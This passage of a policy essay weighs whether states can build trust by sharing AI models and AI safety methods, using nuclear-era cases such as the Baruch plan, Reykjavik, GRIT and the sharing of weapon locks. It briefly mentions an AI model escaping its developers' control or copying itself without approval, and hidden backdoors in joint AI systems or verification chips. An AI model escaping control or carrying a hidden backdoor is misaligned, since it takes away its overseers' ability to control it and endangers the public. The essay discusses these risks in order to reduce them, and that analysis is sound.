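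The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American offer to the United Nations in June 1946, and its order of steps favoured the United States. The Soviet Union would have had to let its resources be surveyed at the start, while the United States gave up little until later. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have stopped partway with little loss. A state that meant to keep its monopoly could have made the same offer. The Soviet Union answered with a plan that reversed the order and required the destruction of all atomic bombs within three months.

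Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would probably have failed on any terms, because the two countries were so far apart and mistrust had grown so much. American officials may also have overestimated how long they could wait. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and he persuaded Truman that the American monopoly would last. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb just under four years after Stimson's memorandum.

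## Can cheap sharing help even if it proves nothing about motives?

Suppose the objection is right and both types of sharer would share the model four months early. The rival learns nothing about the sharer's aims, but it can still repair its software four months sooner, and the sharer no longer has a hacking tool that its rival lacks. These benefits come from having the model, so the rival gets them whether the sharer seeks hegemony or security.

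### A smaller lead

An AI lead may frighten a rival more than a lead in most other technologies. Aarne and Petrie explain that AI can speed up the development of better AI and of other technologies, so a small lead could grow until the laggards had no practical way to catch up. A rival that expects this has a reason to attack early, or to take risks in a rush to gain the lead itself. Aarne and Petrie's balance of power guarantees are meant to remove that reason.

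Sharing is one of several methods Aarne and Petrie consider. States could instead cap the computing power used to train a model. But algorithms would keep improving, and the state with the most chips could put the most AI to work on improving them. A cap on what models can do would be more direct, but it would require tests that a state could not cheat on. Each bloc could also hold a switch that disabled much of the other's AI hardware. Nobody would expect to use it often. It would be meant to give the lagging state enough leverage to make the leader slow down or share.

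Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a hegemony-seeker with a lead has a 5% chance each month of using it to attack, while a security-seeker never attacks. Sharing the model ends the lead at once, so the rival avoids that risk during the months it would have needed to catch up.

| Time to arrival | Risk of attack removed if prior trust is 0.40 | If prior trust is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3% | 4.5% |
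| 4 months | 11% | 17% |
| 12 months | 28% | 41% |

This benefit shrinks as T gets shorter, and so does the sharer's sacrifice. If the rival would have the model next week anyway, sharing it today makes almost no difference to anyone's safety. Distrust made cooperation rarer in the experiment by Yoder and Haynes, but it makes this kind of sharing more useful, because a distrustful rival has more to fear from the sharer's lead and so more to gain when the lead disappears.

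The table is probably too optimistic about voluntary sharing. A hegemony-seeker that planned to attack within four months would value those months too highly to share, so most gifts would come from states that were not about to attack anyway. A binding rule could make states that were planning an attack share too. Aarne and Petrie imagine AI chips that would not run a new model until its developer had shared it, though they think this would be hard to build without a trusted third party to hold the model in the meantime. A rule would also cover every new model, so the leading state would not regain its lead with the next one, although the state with more computing power would keep an advantage.

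President Reagan made an offer of this kind when he met Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986. Gorbachev feared that the United States might strike first and then use the ballistic missile defences it was developing to block Soviet retaliation. According to the American *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Reagan denied any such aim. He proposed a treaty under which both countries would eliminate their ballistic missiles and the United States would share the benefits of its defences. He argued that once the missiles were gone, neither side could gain an advantage by combining offence with defence.

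That argument did not depend on American goodwill. Later in the meeting, Reagan appealed to goodwill by recalling that the United States could have dictated to the whole world when it alone had nuclear weapons, and had not. Gorbachev moved on to his next question. The first argument still required some trust, because the defences did not yet exist and a later president would have had to deliver them. A transfer can make a rival safer regardless of motives only after it has happened.

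### What a refusal reveals

When sharing gives up very little, a state that still refuses to share attracts suspicion. Suppose 95% of security-seekers and 80% of hegemony-seekers would share a certain model, and the rival's prior trust (the probability it assigns to the state being a security-seeker) is 0.40. Out of 100 such states, 38 security-seekers and 48 hegemony-seekers would share, so sharing raises the rival's trust only to 0.44. Only 2 of the 14 that refuse are security-seekers, so a refusal cuts trust to 0.14.

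Stimson had a similar worry in 1945. Britain was already in effect a partner in the bomb, so he thought leaving out the Soviet Union would maintain an "Anglo-Saxon bloc" against it. He expected the Soviets to respond with "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character". Giving some countries access makes the exclusion of others more conspicuous. Chinese officials could see Anthropic's release of Mythos to a limited set of users in the same way.

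However, a refusal is damaging only where sharing is normal, and in 2026 sharing is rare. If 5% of security-seekers and 1% of hegemony-seekers would share, a refusal lowers trust only from 0.40 to 0.39. The firm expectation of sharing that Aarne and Petrie propose would therefore also let the rival learn more from each refusal as more states came to share.

The rival also has to consider innocent explanations for a failure to share, since a law, a treaty or a hostile legislature might prevent a government from sharing, whatever its aims. The next table adds such an obstacle to the example, with an equal chance of affecting either type.

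| Chance that an obstacle prevents sharing | Rival's trust after a refusal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.37 |

Trust after a gift is 0.44 in every row, because the obstacle stops the same share of both types. Even a one-in-ten chance of an obstacle almost halves the damage a refusal does to trust. Domestic law is a better excuse for a company than for a government, which may be able to change the law. A treaty with many other members is a more convincing excuse for a government, since it cannot rewrite the treaty alone.

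Fear of misuse may deter security-seekers more than hegemony-seekers, because security-seekers gain less from the rival's trust and so have less reason to accept the risk. Sharing could then give the rival good reason to trust the sharer less. For example, if 30% of security-seekers and only 20% of hegemony-seekers refused to share, a refusal would raise the rival's trust from 0.40 to 0.50, while sharing would lower it to 0.37.

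A state can make its excuse for withholding a capability more believable by offering help that the excuse does not rule out. If it fears that a rival would strip the safeguards from a hacking model, it can keep the weights and use the model to test the rival's software itself, as China Books Review proposed for Mythos. A state that refuses to do this too must have some other reason for refusing.

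### Starting with small steps

Sharing that reveals little about motives may still be a useful first move. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy called GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction), which he described as "an arms race in reverse". Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reprints his rules. One state publicly announces a modest concession, says it is part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites the other side to respond in some way. It keeps making concessions for a considerable time even if the other side doesn't respond immediately, but takes larger risks only as the other side reciprocates. It also varies the subject of its concessions, from science and culture to trade and disarmament, so that the other side cannot predict the next one.

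An AI sharer following these rules might begin by sharing a model that was about to leak anyway. If the rival reciprocated, for instance by disclosing flaws it had found in American software, the sharer could offer its next model sooner.

The usual example of GRIT in practice is from June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later, Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production. The two governments agreed on a hotline within ten days of Kennedy's speech, and the Soviet Union promised not to test in the atmosphere while they negotiated a treaty.

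Bidgood, a nonproliferation researcher who wants the United States and Russia to try GRIT again, credits Kennedy with using the approach. He notes that Kennedy's papers list a copy of Osgood's book, sent by a correspondent in Michigan. But Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. The two leaders may have acted as Osgood recommended without intending to.

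Neither side gave up anything that would limit its later choices. The test ban treaty still allowed underground tests, and Clinton St. Quarterly quotes a critic who thought the governments signed it only for that reason. A hostile state could have taken every one of these steps, but each step encouraged the next.

The exchange stalled by autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied the episode, found that allies such as West Germany were objecting and that an election year was approaching. The Soviets had also begun to make offers, which Washington had to match or risk spoiling the new mood. The Kennedy administration stopped when further steps might have required more than it was willing to give. This is weak evidence that the early steps were insincere, since a security-seeker facing an election might have stopped too. But the episode shows that easy steps may not lead to difficult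 ones.

Theory gives some support to starting small. Kydd (2000), in *Overcoming Mistrust*, showed formally that small initial gestures can overcome mistrust in a game with any number of players. In a related model, trust can also develop between players who care only about themselves, if they deal with each other repeatedly. This extends the reasoning of *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, where the players have only two rounds to learn about each other.

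A hegemony-seeker could cooperate while the stakes are low and defect once they are high. Nicholas Wheeler, whom Bidgood cites, objects that GRIT has no mechanism to prevent this, and that the temptation to take advantage grows with each round. Osgood seems to have recognised the problem, because when he revised his criteria in 1980 he put much more emphasis on protecting the state that makes the first concessions in case the other side defects.

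How fast the stakes rise makes a large difference. Suppose the rival relaxes one of its precautions after each gift, which gives a hegemony-seeker something to gain by turning on it. To use invented numbers, let that gain be 10 at the first step, and let the hegemony-seeker value a gain one step later at 80% of the same gain now. If the stakes double at each step, it prefers to wait, because 20 at the next step is worth 16 now. If they rise by only 10%, it defects immediately, because 11 at the next step is worth only 8.8 now. The rival has little to lose that early, and it can be fairly confident in any sharer that continues to cooperate.

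A more patient hegemony-seeker is harder to expose. If it values a gain one step later at 95% of the same gain now, it will wait when the next step is 10% larger. It will defect early only if the steps grow by less than about 5%.

Two governments sharing AI may find it hard to take such small steps, because a new model can be far more powerful than the last. But the rival could relax its precautions more slowly than the models improve, opening its own networks or cutting its own forces very gradually. The sharer would also have to be patient, but a security-seeker that saw little response to its largest gifts might give up.

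Misunderstandings can also end a sequence that began well. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, analyse a repeated security dilemma in which states gradually learn about each other's type but can also fall into spirals, traps and cycles of conflict, partly because they observe each other's actions imperfectly. An AI model might be delivered late because it failed a safety test or because the sharer wanted to keep it, and the rival might be unable to tell which. Agreeing in advance on what will be shared and when would make such mistakes less likely.

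### Locks for a rival's weapons

A sharer sometimes benefits directly when its rival has a technology. Self-interest then explains the offer, so the rival doesn't need to look for another motive. Permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, are the standard example. A missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer would have killed Americans whatever the two governments wanted, so the United States was safer with locks on Soviet weapons as well as its own.

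The United States shared basic designs for the locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Bucknall and colleagues write that this was possible because both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough for Americans to explain without revealing sensitive information about their weapons. RAND adds that experts from the two countries had dealt with each other before. A United States seeking hegemony would have had the same reasons to share, so Soviet leaders could have learned little about American aims from the gesture.

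Washington later considered giving the same help to China and Pakistan but decided against it in both cases, although RAND thinks the circumstances tended to favour sharing. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes a newspaper investigation by David Sanger and William Broad, which reported that the Clinton administration held back from helping China in the early 1990s because officials feared the technology would reveal too much about American weapons. Officials had the same fear about Pakistan when they debated helping it after its first nuclear tests in 1998 and again after the attacks of September 2001.

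Government atomic scientists favoured sharing with Pakistan, whose arsenal many nuclear experts in the government considered among the most vulnerable in the world to terrorists. But officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that a transfer would break American law and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. RAND also reports a concern that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness and so increase the overall risk.

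Pakistan had doubts as well. Its officials suspected that American-made parts could contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States disable their warheads. Sharing against a common danger may work without proof of the sharer's wider aims, but the receiver still has to believe that the device does only what the sharer says.

Sharing knowledge avoids much of this problem, since a country that learns how a lock works can build its own without foreign parts. Lewis recalls that a friend argued in 1999, after a military coup in Pakistan, for declassifying basic information about the locks. Publishing it would also have meant that Washington didn't have to deal with each country separately, but any information that exposed weaknesses in American weapons would have reached everyone.

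RAND also blames a lack of earlier contact for the failures with China and Pakistan. But Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recounts that China and the United States had by then begun cooperating on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety, starting soon after the political opening of the early 1970s, with China "eager to learn". This civil cooperation evidently did not give American officials enough confidence to discuss weapon design.

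### Sharing AI safety methods

Like the locks, methods for keeping AI under control can protect the country that shares them. If a Chinese model escaped its developers' control or helped terrorists make a biological weapon, Americans could suffer too. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a technique that reliably made an AI system less likely to copy or improve itself without human approval. A state could share it to reduce the risk to everyone, provided that doing so revealed no sensitive information.

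Leakage is not an objection to this kind of sharing, because the sharer wants its rival to have the method. A short T only limits how much sharing achieves. Safety methods may also take longer to reach the rival than capabilities do, since a developer trying to catch up has more reason to copy what makes a model powerful than what makes it safe. Sharing could then give the rival methods it would otherwise have neglected for years.

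Safety methods are often harder to separate from dangerous capabilities than a lock is from a warhead. RAND describes several ways in which they overlap:

- Developers use human ratings of a model's answers to train it towards values they approve of, and the same technique works for the values of the Chinese Communist Party.
- A test of whether a model can help with hacking can also serve to train it in hacking.
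- Research into how models work internally, which aims to show whether they are safe, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs. These would help Chinese developers who are short of chips.

Even a method with no such overlap could lead the rival to use AI more boldly. RAND compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which let people "drive faster and more dangerously". A Chinese military that trusted its AI more might use it for more tasks, much as better locks might have led Pakistan to keep its weapons more ready for use. Whether sharing reduces the total danger depends on how much safer each system becomes and how many more systems the rival uses.

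Bucknall and colleagues consider how joint safety research could harm the participants. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere or help one side catch up. It could also expose national secrets, as tests for biological or nuclear knowledge might, or let one participant hide a backdoor in a joint system. They conclude that research on verification (ways to check what another party is doing with its AI) and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation. RAND prefers to avoid technical matters and start with subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. Others may be able to learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of its AI regulations in force in January 2025 required some form of it.

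Sharing verification research might also make later, larger gifts more convincing, even if it revealed nothing about motives. Methods for checking large training runs would make it harder for a sharer to hide a better model.

The suspicion that troubled Pakistan would also apply to verification equipment. Aarne and Petrie note that some people suspect the NSA of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards, so China would have reason to distrust an American-designed security chip. If engineers from both countries designed the chip together and had to justify every choice, a backdoor would be much harder to hide. Alternatively, the device could contain two processors, one made by each country to the same specification, and lock itself if their outputs differed. Each country could then trust the device without trusting the other's processor, though both would still have to trust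 the casing that protected the comparison.

Either approach would require engineers who already work together. American and Chinese academics have such ties. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the leading source of foreign co-authors for American researchers on AI safety, and had stayed in the lead since. Official ties are weaker. The two governments opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016, but NTI (2026), an American nuclear risk reduction organisation, writes that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. In July 2026 the centre hosted a meeting of non-governmental experts instead. The channel for AI incidents that Washington announced in September could help rebuild official contact, since each side can report an accident without handing over a model.
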